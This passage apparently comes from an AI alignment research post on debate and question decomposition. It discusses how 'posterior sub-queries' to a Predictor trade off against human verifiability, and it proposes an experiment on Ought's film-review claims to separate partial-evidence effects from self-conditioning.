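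Expert knowledge presents a similar difficulty. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by reasoning step by step and knowledge gained by seeing many examples. An experienced engineer might look at a gate and be 90% sure that it will jam. The engineer may well be right, yet have no explicit argument that would justify the 90% to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, which might reach an answer by a short computation that would be too long to write out in human-readable form.

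Posterior sub-queries need only a weaker version of the premise. The Predictor learns from examples, so the proposer can query it directly for the engineer's kind of judgement, without dividing that judgement into steps a layperson could follow. The Predictor only has to estimate the parts better than it estimates the whole. A single round of queries still can't solve problems that need many sequential steps, however well the proposer splits them.

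The weaker premise makes supervision harder. If a sub-query is too hard for a person to check, its answer is only as trustworthy as the Predictor's training, and splitting the question no longer makes the reasoning easier to verify. Smaller parts are easier to check, but there are more of them, and they may lose the context that made the answer clear.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of isolation by giving a language model Ought's film-review claims in three ways: with only the short quotes, with the full review, and with the full review plus the model's own earlier answers. Comparing the first two would show what a worker loses by seeing only part of the evidence, and comparing the last two would show the effect of self-conditioning. Posterior sub-queries aim to remove only the effect of self-conditioning.
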